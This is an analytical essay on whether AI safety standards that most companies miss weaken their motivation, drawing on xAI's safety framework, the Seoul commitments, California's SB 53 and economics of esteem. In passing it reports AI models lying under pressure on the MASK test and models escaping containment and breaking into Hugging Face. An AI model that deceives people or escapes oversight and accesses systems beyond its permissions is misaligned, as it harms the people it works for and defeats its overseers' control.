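# Do demanding public safety standards weaken AI companies' motivation when most fall short?

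## What AI companies are asked to do, and what falling short means

A public safety standard in the AI industry is any openly stated expectation of what a company should do to keep its systems safe. Companies write some of these standards for themselves, governments negotiate others, and outside groups grade companies against their own lists. Nearly all of them date from 2023 or later, and most began without legal force. Companies often fall short of them, which has started an argument about the standards themselves. Some people think a standard that nearly every company misses weakens the motivation it was supposed to supply. Others think such a standard is still useful, or that how demanding it is doesn't matter.

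xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers a plain case. In May 2024 it joined fifteen other organisations in promising the British and South Korean governments that it would publish a safety framework before a summit in France the following February. A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which protections it will then apply. xAI's draft of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, and the company then missed the date of 10 May that it had set itself for a final version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The fuller framework came on 20 August. In it xAI (2025) made deployment conditional on a "dishonesty rate" below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when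 asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. A model could contradict its own beliefs on 49 questions in 100 and still pass.

Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety summary for a new coding model, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that programmers would use it for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern for the time being. The sentence that sets the threshold has no exception for coding models. Gallagher thinks the model's use for coding is a reason for more concern, since a coding agent acts with some independence and the risk of losing control of it is arguably greater. A critic on the forum LessWrong pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI never directly acknowledged breaking its own rule.

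Gallagher's article comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, and it makes similar complaints about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of these complaints are open to dispute. But if they are roughly right, and all the leading companies miss or abandon their own rules, does the 71.9% still embarrass anyone?

### Who writes the standards, and who checks

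Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have followed (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Each company sets its own danger thresholds, runs the tests and judges whether it has passed. For most of this period, a company that failed its own framework risked little beyond bad press. That changed somewhat in January 2026, when the California law SB 53 took effect. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they do. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and compares that with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The law also leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed policy outside the law's reach.

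Governments have brokered a different sort of standard, the voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law obliges a company to make or keep. In 2023 the White House collected pledges on marking AI-generated content, on cybersecurity and on research into the risks to society. Companies had no legal duty to honour them, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which xAI signed, were more demanding. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them. Each also agreed to a pause commitment, a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection could keep its risk under the threshold. The text provides for no inspector or penalty,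 and signatories need only explain how outsiders take part in checking them, "if at all". Each company also chooses its own thresholds, so what the Seoul pledge requires in practice depends mostly on the companies' own frameworks.

The newest of these pledges is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team verify them, hire an external auditor, and have a board committee oversee this work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the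 companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and would aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

OpenAI had by then named four outside evaluators and cited the accord as one reason. But California sued the company the same week over a string of loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the best known, in July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The lawsuit and the public scandal were also putting pressure on OpenAI, so nobody can credit the pledge alone for its decision to name evaluators.

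Groups outside the companies and governments publish scorecards, which rate several companies against one list of criteria. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that five of the nine answered the survey and none scored above a C+. Axios adds that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its worries. Mistral, a French developer that received a failing grade, objects that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. A bad grade brings a company bad publicity, but it does not necessarily mean the company has broken its word, because it may never have accepted the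 criteria.

### Four kinds of shortfall

When someone writes that most AI companies fall short, the count usually mixes several quite different things.

A company may never adopt the standard. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, included twelve companies with published frameworks as of December 2025. Six others had promised to publish one by signing the Seoul commitments but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework either, according to the Future of Life Institute, but METR does not list them as signatories, so they have not broken a Seoul commitment.

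A company may adopt a standard and then break it, as xAI did, but few breaches are that clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that its framework required these safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. No one outside OpenAI was responsible for settling the question before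 the release.

Companies can also rewrite a standard before it binds them, which leaves no breach to report. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, and the Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided theirs. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, but abandoning a pause commitment seems hard to reconcile with its clause on not deploying at all. People disagree about whether an open revision counts as a failure. Williams and Freund were dismayed at first, but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that nobody would have honoured.

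Finally, a company may meet a standard without showing that it has. Google's framework calls for new evaluations whenever an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that more than doubled an earlier Gemini model's score on a reasoning test. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, a spokesperson first pointed to those of the older model, then added that Google had carried out further ones and found the system safe to launch. Google may have done so, but outsiders can't tell whether it kept the evaluations private or never ran them. The same problem arose with xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 with no safety report (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). By late August, xAI was citing a Grok 4 model card, so at least some of the testing was made public late.

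The rules let companies keep some safety information private. Seoul signatories may withhold information that is commercially sensitive or would increase risk if released. SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and they must tell a state office but not the public. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as not requiring OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. As of that July 2026 article, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Those disclosures make them look worse than companies that have disclosed nothing, but the difference may only be that they were more candid.

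### What it means that most fall short

Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which are shared beliefs about what people ought to do, from descriptive norms, which are shared beliefs about what people actually do. The Seoul commitments were an attempt to build an injunctive norm that a serious company should set limits and stop at them. Every headline announcing that most companies have failed strengthens the descriptive norm that companies don't do this.

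The scoring method also affects how widespread the failure looks. A pass-or-fail standard gives credit only for full compliance, while a graded one gives credit for each step. xAI's threshold is pass-or-fail, so a rate of 71.9% counts as the same failure as 51% would. The Midas Project (2025) applied pass-or-fail scoring to the sixteen Seoul signatories in February 2025 and found that most had not met every component of the promise. METR's December list would have looked rather encouraging to someone who gave credit for publishing any framework.

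Hypocrisy means professing or demanding a standard that one does not keep oneself. A company can end it by behaving better or by professing less. DeepSeek has no framework, so it cannot be a hypocrite about one, however little it does. xAI can be accused of hypocrisy because it set a threshold, and it would have avoided the charge by setting none. That should be a little worrying to anyone who cares more about safety than consistency.

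Most companies may miss a given standard because it is too high. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's revision, says the strictest grade of protection against model theft is not currently possible. The burden of a standard also depends on what rivals do. A company that pauses alone loses ground to those that carry on, so a pause might be ruinous for one company but bearable if every company kept to it.

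Companies may also fall short because they make too little effort. Publishing a framework cannot be very hard, since a dozen companies have done it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says SB 53's minimum requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A demanding standard is one so hard to meet that most of the companies it applies to fall short. If companies miss an easy standard out of neglect, their failure is not evidence of how demanding standards affect motivation.

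The remaining possibility is that nobody enforces the standard. A company that is able to comply, and even intends to, could then let a deadline pass whenever a product is ready, because it would face no consequences.

These explanations can all be true of the same company, but they should produce different patterns of compliance. If the standard is too demanding, even companies with large safety teams and evident good intentions should miss it. If the problem is a lack of effort, some companies should meet the standard with resources the others could also commit. If the problem is a lack of enforcement, compliance should rise when a penalty is introduced and the text stays the same. SB 53 comes close to testing this last explanation, but companies can revise the text when the penalty takes effect, and Anthropic's separate compliance document suggests that at least one company saw a reason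 to do so.

Four views of what to do about all this are in play:

- A standard that nearly everyone misses stops motivating, because it breeds hypocrisy, makes criticism count for less, and leads to overexposure, a state in which nearly everyone is open to justified criticism and those who endorse the standard most openly are the easiest targets.
- High standards still pull behaviour upward, even among companies that never reach them.
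- Companies and their critics should state what safety requires separately from what any one company promises to do.
- The height of the bar matters less than whether missing it costs anything.

If missing standards weakens motivation, companies that fall short should then try less hard or stop endorsing the standard, and an easier standard should produce more actual safety work than a harder one. If defenders of high standards are right, companies that fall short of a high standard should still do more than they would under a low one, and should do less once someone lowers it. If separating what is needed from what companies promise works, companies should keep their promises and continue to move toward the larger goal. The approach has failed if that goal stops affecting what they do. If penalties are what matter, raising or lowering an unenforced standard should change very little, while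 adding a penalty to the same standard should change a lot.

Most of these predictions are hard to test because they compare what a company did with what it would have done under another standard, which nobody can observe. Gallagher reports that xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in just under the threshold that Grok Code Fast 1 had missed by more than twenty points. The threshold may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or xAI may have tuned a model to pass one published test, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

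## The case for standards that most companies can meet

One argument for easier standards starts from what a standard is for. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made it in *The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was writing about individuals, and about activists who think hardly anyone is a good person, since the vegetarian still eats cheese and the cyclist still uses electricity from coal. Alexander asks what the label "good person" is useful for, without trying to prove the activists wrong about ethics. People who have earned the label can feel proud and expect praise, and the rest get guilt and blame. The label is therefore an incentive, and he treats how much someone must do to earn it as a question of social engineering.

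He compares setting safety standards to setting sales targets. If the head of a small vacuum cleaner company tells her best salesman to sell a billion vacuums a year, she might as well have set no target, because he will fail whatever he does. If she offers him a bonus for selling 10% more than last year, he may well try. A useful target is one that each person could realistically meet or miss.

Alexander then restates this as a pricing problem in which society sells moral respectability and people pay for it in effort. If the price is too low, society misses out on effort that people would have made, and if it is too high, nobody buys. Because society has a monopoly on respectability and can hand out more of it at no cost, the best price is the one that brings in the most total effort. Alexander admits that he has no idea how to calculate it.

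His evidence comes mostly from his own life. He used to think he should give more to charity, but that he would still be a bad person if he did, because he could always have given more. So he kept giving the same small amount. Then he met a group of people who all gave 10% of their income and agreed that this was enough to feel proud of, and he immediately pledged 10%. He had a similar experience with vegetarianism, which he kept abandoning because he can't stomach vegetables. He has found it easier to keep a laxer rule, which allows him fish at home and most meat in restaurants, and he now eats much less meat than before. One man's account of his own motives is weak evidence about companies, but it illustrates what the view predicts, since he did more when the standard was lower.

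### Ten firms

An invented example shows how the pricing argument works. Ten AI firms each want the public to regard them as "responsible developers". The first will bear a cost of up to 1 unit for this status, the second up to 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth. The standard is pass-or-fail. A firm meets it if the cost is within its limit, and otherwise does nothing, because a near miss earns no status. No firm does more than the standard requires.

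If the standard costs *b* units, then 11 − *b* firms will meet it, and their total effort is *b* × (11 − *b*).

| Cost of the standard | Firms that meet it | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Each firm's own limit | 10 | 55 |

Total effort peaks when the standard requires 5 or 6 units of effort from each firm, even though four or five of the ten firms fail to meet it. At 10 units, total effort is no higher than at 1 unit, and a single firm does all the work. The pricing argument therefore supports raising a standard that every company passes comfortably.

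The last row shows what would happen if each firm had to do exactly as much as it could bear. Alexander calls this price discrimination, after charging rich customers more than poor ones. He thinks society is bad at it, but that individuals can do it for themselves because they know roughly what they can manage. Safety frameworks already resemble this, because each company picks its own thresholds.

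The 55 units depend on every firm being honest about its limit. A firm that could bear 9 units can get the same status for 3 by claiming that 3 is the most it can manage. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2018), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel accepts that some people really are doing all they can, but thinks most of us should doubt it when we believe this of ourselves. He also expects people to choose moral standards that flatter their vices. xAI's lenient honesty threshold looked a lot like a standard the company had chosen to suit itself.

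### What the status is worth

There is good reason to doubt the example's assumption that each firm's limit stays the same however many other firms have the status. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit (2000) argue that people judge one another largely by comparison with how others in the same group behave. If most dog owners clean up after their dogs, the neighbours will think badly of someone who doesn't, but they will mind much less if hardly anyone does. A householder who clears litter from the pavement likewise earns more admiration where nobody else does it.

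One argument for easier standards is that when nearly every company misses a standard, missing it does little damage to any one company's reputation. But a company that meets a demanding standard when its rivals don't should get more credit than it would for meeting an easy one.

This could change the result of the ten-firm example. Suppose the status is worth 50% more to each firm when no more than four firms have it. The firms whose limits were 7, 8, 9 and 10 would then meet a standard of 10 units, for a total effort of 40 units, compared with 30 units from a standard of 5 or 6. A moderate premium for rarity is enough to make the demanding standard better, but the simple pricing model leaves this premium out. Nobody seems to have measured it for AI companies, and I would want to know how large it is before accepting the model's result.

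Frank and Pettit (2018), in *Corporations in the Economy of Esteem*, suggest how a rare practice might become common. Their example is recycling, and they admit that the account is somewhat speculative. Early recyclers earned praise because they were few. As more people joined, recycling became less impressive, and the movement might have stalled. But by then so many people recycled that it had become shameful not to, and shame replaced praise as the motive. Governments had also made recycling easier. If this account is right, a demanding standard can work as long as enough companies, and not just one or two, eventually meet it to make falling short shameful.

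Frank and Pettit also doubt that companies care about esteem as much as people do. A board that wants to maximise shareholder value has little reason to bind itself to an inflexible rule. An executive who wants to bend the rule can say he is doing it for the company, and his colleagues may admire his loyalty. Employees are a more promising source of pressure. In one large sample of recent college graduates, those in the most socially responsible jobs earned less than half as much as those in the least responsible ones. Some of that gap probably reflects other differences between the jobs. But if skilled staff will accept lower pay to work somewhere they can be proud of, a company has a financial reason to want the status even if its customers ignore it.

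### Endorsing a standard without acting on it

A firm that finds a standard too expensive to meet can do nothing, or it can endorse the standard and then not follow it. Endorsing the standard takes little effort, and outsiders can see it immediately, whereas compliance is expensive and hard to check. The more expensive compliance is, the more tempted a firm will be to seek approval without doing the work.

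*Social norms*, a newsletter essay on the drawbacks of norms, offers a reason why standards might gradually become too hard to meet. It points out that holding a moral belief requires no sacrifice. Wearing a suit becomes more uncomfortable in hot weather, but believing that other people should wear suits does not. Likewise, a critic gives up nothing by believing that an AI company should do more, so the critic may not demand less when the demands become harder to meet. The essay adds that social media has made what people say much more visible than what they do, which encourages lip service.

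Schwitzgebel imagines an ethics professor who argues convincingly for vegetarianism in class, then eats a cheeseburger in the cafeteria. He also has some data on people who endorse a standard and don't act on it. In 2009 he and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in five American states. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, about the same as the 38% for everyone surveyed.

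Schwitzgebel's explanation, which he calls a conjecture, is that most people look at how their peers behave and aim to be about as moral. When the professor concludes that eating meat is wrong, he thinks less of nearly everyone, including himself, and keeps eating what his colleagues eat. Schwitzgebel notes, though, that in most experiments on following the crowd, only a minority of people changed what they did.

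The survey supports only part of the argument against demanding standards. It suggests that people can endorse a strict standard without living up to it, but not that endorsing it made the ethicists behave worse, since they ate meat about as often as everyone else. To show that hypocrisy weakens motivation, one would need to find companies doing less safety work after endorsing a standard than they would have done without it. This could happen, for example, if a public endorsement satisfies the customers and employees who were asking for the work.

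If Schwitzgebel is right and his claim extends to companies, then lowering a standard may not achieve much either. Companies that copy their peers will look at what those peers do, and calling the same conduct a pass doesn't change it. An easier standard would help only if it persuaded some companies to do more, so that the others had something better to copy. Alexander considers a more hopeful rule, that everyone should try to be better than average. The average would keep rising if everyone followed that rule, but not if everyone were content to match the average.

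### Why silence becomes safer

Overexposure can develop even if every company is sincere. Suppose nearly every company misses a standard. Critics could fairly attack any of them, but the easiest evidence to find is what the companies have published. A company that has announced a threshold and then reported a test result above it has given critics everything they need for an accusation. If it had published neither, critics would first have to argue about what it should have promised and then find out what its models do. So they go after the company that published more. Its rivals notice, and next time they make vaguer promises or none. Eventually, few companies are willing to defend the standard in public, and outsiders know less about how any of them are doing.

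The premises of this argument come from Brennan and Pettit, who expect people to want a large audience for their merits and a small one for their failings. Their later paper, *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), adds that the incentive to behave well grows with the chance of being observed and the size of the audience. *Social norms* comes closer to the argument itself by describing "normative entrepreneurs" who coordinate attacks on people who break norms and may exploit those attacks for their own benefit. But none of these works claims that the most vocal supporters of a standard make the easiest targets. That is an informal inference, though the containment escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed make it plausible.

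A serious objection to treating exposure as a defect is that it also gives companies a reason to keep their promises. Frank and Pettit recommend that companies make bold public commitments because breaking them would be a publicity disaster. An executive who is tempted to cut corners would then have to propose risking that disaster. They concede that this doesn't always work, and cite Volkswagen, whose executives broke the company's pledges anyway. An easier standard would reduce the risk of embarrassment that discourages companies from making promises, but it would also reduce the pressure to keep them.

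The overexposure argument is much stronger if customers, employees and reviewers forget about a company that publishes nothing. If they assume the worst about it instead, the company gains little by keeping quiet.

Companies that fail a standard can also attack it. Alexander sees a political advantage in setting the bar at the average, because there will then always be as many good people as bad, and the bad can't easily take over and declare themselves the good ones. If nine in ten companies fail, most of the industry has a reason to discredit the test. Brennan and Pettit describe a similar response from academics with weak research records, who argue, often sincerely, that teaching should count for more. Mistral's complaint that the *AI Safety Index* penalises open models fits this pattern, though it could also be fair.

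### When a charge fits everyone

Criticism of a company is most useful when people learn something about the company from it. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that half of all AI companies are careless and half are careful, and that every careless company fails a certain standard. If only one careful company in ten also fails, learning that a company has failed raises the chance that it is careless from 50% to about 91%. If the standard is so demanding that nine careful companies in ten fail, the chance rises only to about 53%. The criticism is equally true in both cases, but in the second it gives customers and job applicants almost no reason to go elsewhere.

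Criticism is weaker still when other companies also fall short. Frank and Pettit observe that dishonesty among politicians may be too common to attract comment, while a dishonest monk would be disgraced. A company can also point out that its critics fail the same standard, which may undermine their standing to complain. It can then put up with the criticism or wait for critics to turn to someone else.

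In this example, only careful companies pass the harder standard, so a pass is rare but reliable evidence that a company is careful. A standard can therefore identify unusually careful companies even if it is useless for identifying careless ones. Which kind of standard is better depends on whether the public wants to reward the best companies or put pressure on the worst.

A failure also isn't acceptable just because it is common. Schwitzgebel gives the example of an insurance adjuster who delays someone's health coverage on flimsy grounds, betting that the person won't sue. The adjuster has acted wrongly even if most of his colleagues would do the same. It may be unfair to blame him more than them, but Schwitzgebel thinks he still deserves some blame. An AI company that releases a dangerous model is in much the same position. However, blame can be deserved without changing behaviour, and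 the case for easier standards is about whether blame changes behaviour.

### What partial credit would change

Giving companies credit for partial compliance helps less than one might expect, even though much of this argument seems to depend on the standard being pass-or-fail. Suppose the ten firms have their original limits, the full standard is 10 units, and each unit of effort earns a firm one tenth of the status. The firm with a limit of 4 values the whole status at 4 units, so a tenth of it is worth 0.4 units. Earning that tenth takes a full unit of effort, so the firm still does nothing. The same is true of every firm except the tenth, and total effort stays at 10 units.

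Partial credit works here only if the early steps bring more than a proportional share of the status. Suppose a firm can get 80% of the status for 4 units of effort. The six firms with limits of 5 or more will do that much, including firms that had given up, and total effort rises to 24. But the tenth firm, the most willing, drops from 10 units to 4, because the remaining 20% of the status isn't worth another 6 units to it.

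Partial credit may work better for real safety work than in this example, because the first steps are often the cheapest. Publishing a framework costs far less than protecting a model from the most capable thieves. When early steps are cheap enough, even proportional credit can make them worthwhile.

Partial credit is the most effective way to restore the force of criticism. Grades separate near misses from bad failures, unless all the companies get similarly low grades. Even under a pass-or-fail rule, critics can show some of this difference by reporting how far each company fell short, though readers who look only at the result will miss it.

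Hypocrisy should also become less common, since a company could get some credit for honestly saying that it had gone part of the way. Karnofsky favours separating what safety requires from what a company promises, which might help for a similar reason. Neither change would stop a company from claiming more than it had done.

Overexposure would be harder to fix because it comes from disclosure. A detailed scorecard gives critics more specific failures to ask about, and the companies that answer it most fully still give them the most to criticize. Partial credit would solve this only if a company gained more by disclosing a failure than it lost when people heard about it.

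### When a few companies matter most

Alexander's essay discusses an exception that matters a good deal for AI. A friend objected that maximising total moral effort might be the wrong goal, because sometimes a few people's extraordinary effort matters more than everyone else's modest contribution. A billionaire's donations, for example, can do more good than those of thousands of ordinary people. Alexander initially replies that his argument still applies among exceptional people, especially if the standard measures effort. Asking everyone for 10% of their income makes more sense for billionaires than asking everyone for $100.

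Alexander then concedes that this reply may fail in two cases. First, society might be able to pressure billionaires and brilliant scientists into doing far more than average, and a general rule that slightly above average is good enough could undermine that pressure. Second, some work requires a great deal from the same person. Someone may need five years to learn the basics of cancer research or AI research before contributing anything, and an hour of a stranger's time is almost useless by comparison. He thinks the highest possible standards might be best for this sort of work, because most people would give up but a few would do a lot, and that could be better than everyone doing a little.

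The pricing model leads to the same conclusion when firms are very unequal. Suppose nine firms will each put in at most 2 units of effort, and the tenth will put in up to 30. A standard that requires 2 units produces 20 in total, while one that requires 30 produces 30, even though nine of the ten firms fail it. So even on Alexander's reasoning, the fact that most companies miss a standard doesn't show that it is too high. That also depends on how much the few companies that meet it are doing.

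His AI example concerns individual researchers and doesn't necessarily apply to companies following safety rules. If one company finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying, its rivals may be able to copy the method even if they didn't help find it. For that kind of research, a demanding standard that inspires one company could be worth having. Preventing accidents is different, because the least careful company can release a dangerous model however careful the others are. In the original ten-firm example, every firm makes some effort only when the standard is 1 unit. Someone mainly worried about the least careful company should therefore want a lower standard than the one that maximises total effort, but could still expect far more from the few companies with the money and staff to do the research.

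## The case for keeping standards high even when most fail them

Alexander asks which standard gets the most effort out of people. Defenders of high standards tend to start by asking how much protection a dangerous system needs. A bridge that has to carry forty tonnes still has to carry forty even if most builders stop at twenty. Similarly, they see a safety standard as a claim about what would make a system safe, and low compliance doesn't make that claim false.

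A researcher working on AI alignment argued similarly in a comment on Chappell's *Imperfection is OK* (2024), an essay on moral failings. The commenter quoted the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that life does not grade on a curve, and that even the best physicist in ancient Greece couldn't calculate how an apple falls. The commenter expects to do more good than nearly anyone, but thinks that if he stops there, the amount of tragedy in the world will stay about the same. In a concession to Alexander's side, he thinks that easier standards suit most people, and that anyone who becomes less effective by feeling inadequate should choose one.

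Treating a standard as a claim about safety assumes that whoever wrote it knows what safety requires. Engineers can load a bridge until it breaks, but nobody has a comparable test for most AI risks. xAI's limit of one dishonest answer in two looks more like a guess than a measurement. So low compliance can be weak evidence against a standard. If careful companies with large safety teams skip a precaution because they have found it useless, the standard is probably wrong. The evidence is much weaker if companies skip the precaution because they never hired anyone to work on it.

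### When half the protection is no protection

In the ten-firm example, total effort peaked when the standard was 5 or 6 units. But suppose effort below 8 units provides no protection.

| Cost of the standard | Firms that meet it | Total effort | Protected firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

A standard of 5 gets six firms to comply but protects none of them. A standard of 8 produces less total effort but protects three firms. Raising the standard above 8 only reduces the number of firms that comply, so the example supports setting it at the threshold of 8 and no higher.

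Even with a standard of 8, seven firms remain unprotected, which matters a lot if one accident anywhere could be catastrophic. If each unprotected firm has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster and protected firms have none, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65% with a standard of 5 and 52% with a standard of 8. But if protection is gradual, and each unit of effort takes one percentage point off a firm's risk, the chance is about 52% with a standard of 5 and 55% with a standard of 8, so the easier standard is slightly safer.

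The choice between the two standards therefore depends on how a particular precaution works. The benefit of looking for flaws in a model seems to grow fairly gradually, since each flaw that testers find and fix leaves one fewer. Security against theft probably has several thresholds, one for each kind of thief. A company that can stop amateurs but not a foreign intelligence service has achieved something, unless the intelligence service was the main worry.

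### Hypocrisy that helps

If most companies endorse a high standard and miss it, there will be a lot of hypocrisy. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that some hypocrisy is worth having. He was responding to people who attack AI labs for admitting that AI could cause human extinction while continuing to build it. His examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

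In Critch's example of reformative hypocrisy, a lab says that nobody should build AGI without adequate regulation and that no such regulation exists. It says it is building AGI anyway and making a lot of money, while calling for regulation. A lab engaged in erosive hypocrisy also says that building AGI without regulation should be illegal. But it considers regulation hopeless, so since building AGI is legal, it will go ahead and see what happens.

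Both labs build AGI and are open about it. The reformative lab puts some of its resources into getting the rule adopted, while the erosive lab encourages everyone else to give up on it. Critch compares reformative hypocrisy to a negative feedback loop, in which a harmful activity supports the effort to restrain it. He thinks refusing to build AGI shows high integrity but is not obviously better, and may sometimes be worse.

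He also describes dishonest hypocrisy, such as a lab saying that nobody should build AGI while secretly building it, or publicly calling for regulation while covertly undermining it.

One reader thinks Elon Musk is causing vast harm, but still thought it unfair that people mock him for calling for a pause in AI development and then founding an AI lab. Musk had urged Congress and state governors to regulate AI and had supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another reader objected to the word hypocrisy altogether, arguing that someone who favours higher taxes isn't a hypocrite for not sending the government extra money.

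The tax comparison works for a company that wants a law to bind everyone and behaves like its rivals until there is one. It works less well for a company that breaks its own safety framework, because it had already promised to follow the framework and didn't need its rivals' agreement to do so. To count as reformative in Critch's sense, the company would have had to admit that Grok Code Fast 1 broke xAI's honesty rule and push for a rule binding on itself and its competitors.

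Abram Demski argues more generally, in *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, that people's failure to follow their own advice is usually a poor reason to doubt it. He hesitates to advise others to get a driving licence because he doesn't have one, although that has almost nothing to do with whether they should. When a friend admits to not following their own advice, his confidence in the advice drops by about half, and on reflection he usually can't justify the drop. He grants that hypocrisy always means something has gone wrong, but compares the hypocrite to a traveller, who is also not yet where he wants to be and wouldn't get there by avoiding travel.

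A commenter replied that people gain status by preaching a difficult virtue, and that those who don't practise it have stolen that status at other people's expense. Demski came to agree in part. He had been treating everything people say about good conduct as advice, when some of it sets norms. A hypocrite can set norms that suit himself, and calling out the hypocrisy may be the only practical way to expose them. In those cases, Demski accepts that hypocrisy should count fairly strongly against the norm as well as the person.

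The concession applies to safety standards because they are norms. It applies most clearly to frameworks that companies write for themselves, since a company can win approval for a rule designed to be convenient. It gives much less reason to doubt a standard that an outside group wrote and the company never endorsed.

Chappell, who teaches applied ethics, worries that the fear of hypocrisy harms honest discussion. He thinks it makes people feel safer with a low standard than with a high one they sometimes miss, even if the high standard leads them to behave better. He tells his students that he still eats meat sometimes and doesn't really think he can justify it, hoping they will feel free to admit similar things. He doesn't object to achievable targets, and quotes Alexander's 10% rule for charity with approval, but he doesn't want people to pretend that whatever they manage to do is ideal.

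Chappell is reporting an impression, but some experiments suggest that people are judged harshly for admitting to a low standard. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes studies in which people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable got poor moral ratings however they behaved. Participants put more trust in people who condemned all lying and then lied. Local government officials across the United States predicted that their constituents would react the same way. If the public judges companies like this, a company has a reason to endorse a strict standard whether or not it plans to follow it. That would keep high standards popular but make endorsements less trustworthy.

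### When the standard follows practice

Lowering a standard to match what companies do could start a longer decline. In the original example, the standard is 8 units, and three of the ten firms do 8 units each while seven do nothing, so the average is 2.4. If the standard is reset to that average, eight firms comply, but the new average is only 1.92. If the standard keeps following the average, it settles at about 0.9. Every firm then passes, but total effort has fallen from 24 units to about 9.

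The decline happens because the average includes firms that do nothing. A single cut from 8 to 5, with no further changes, would raise total effort to 30. So the example is a reason not to tie a standard to current practice, but it doesn't rule out every reduction.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to this kind of drift. Normalization of deviance occurs when people repeatedly depart from a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the departure gradually comes to seem normal. They needn't be reckless, and may sincerely believe they are being safe.

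The idea comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. For years, engineers documented erosion in the O-ring seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and each successful flight made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather. They were overruled, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had once required people to show that a flight was safe, but by the time of the launch, as Barkett and colleagues describe it, anyone who wanted to stop a flight had to prove it was unsafe.

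The paper adds two more cases. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had got used to handling small faults with improvised fixes. Boeing gradually gave a piece of flight-control software on the 737 MAX more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Someone judged each change acceptable. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

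Barkett and colleagues attribute the drift to four things:

- Commercial or political pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People take the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Warnings get lost between departments and never reach those who could act on them.
- Overseers grow too close to the organisations they oversee.

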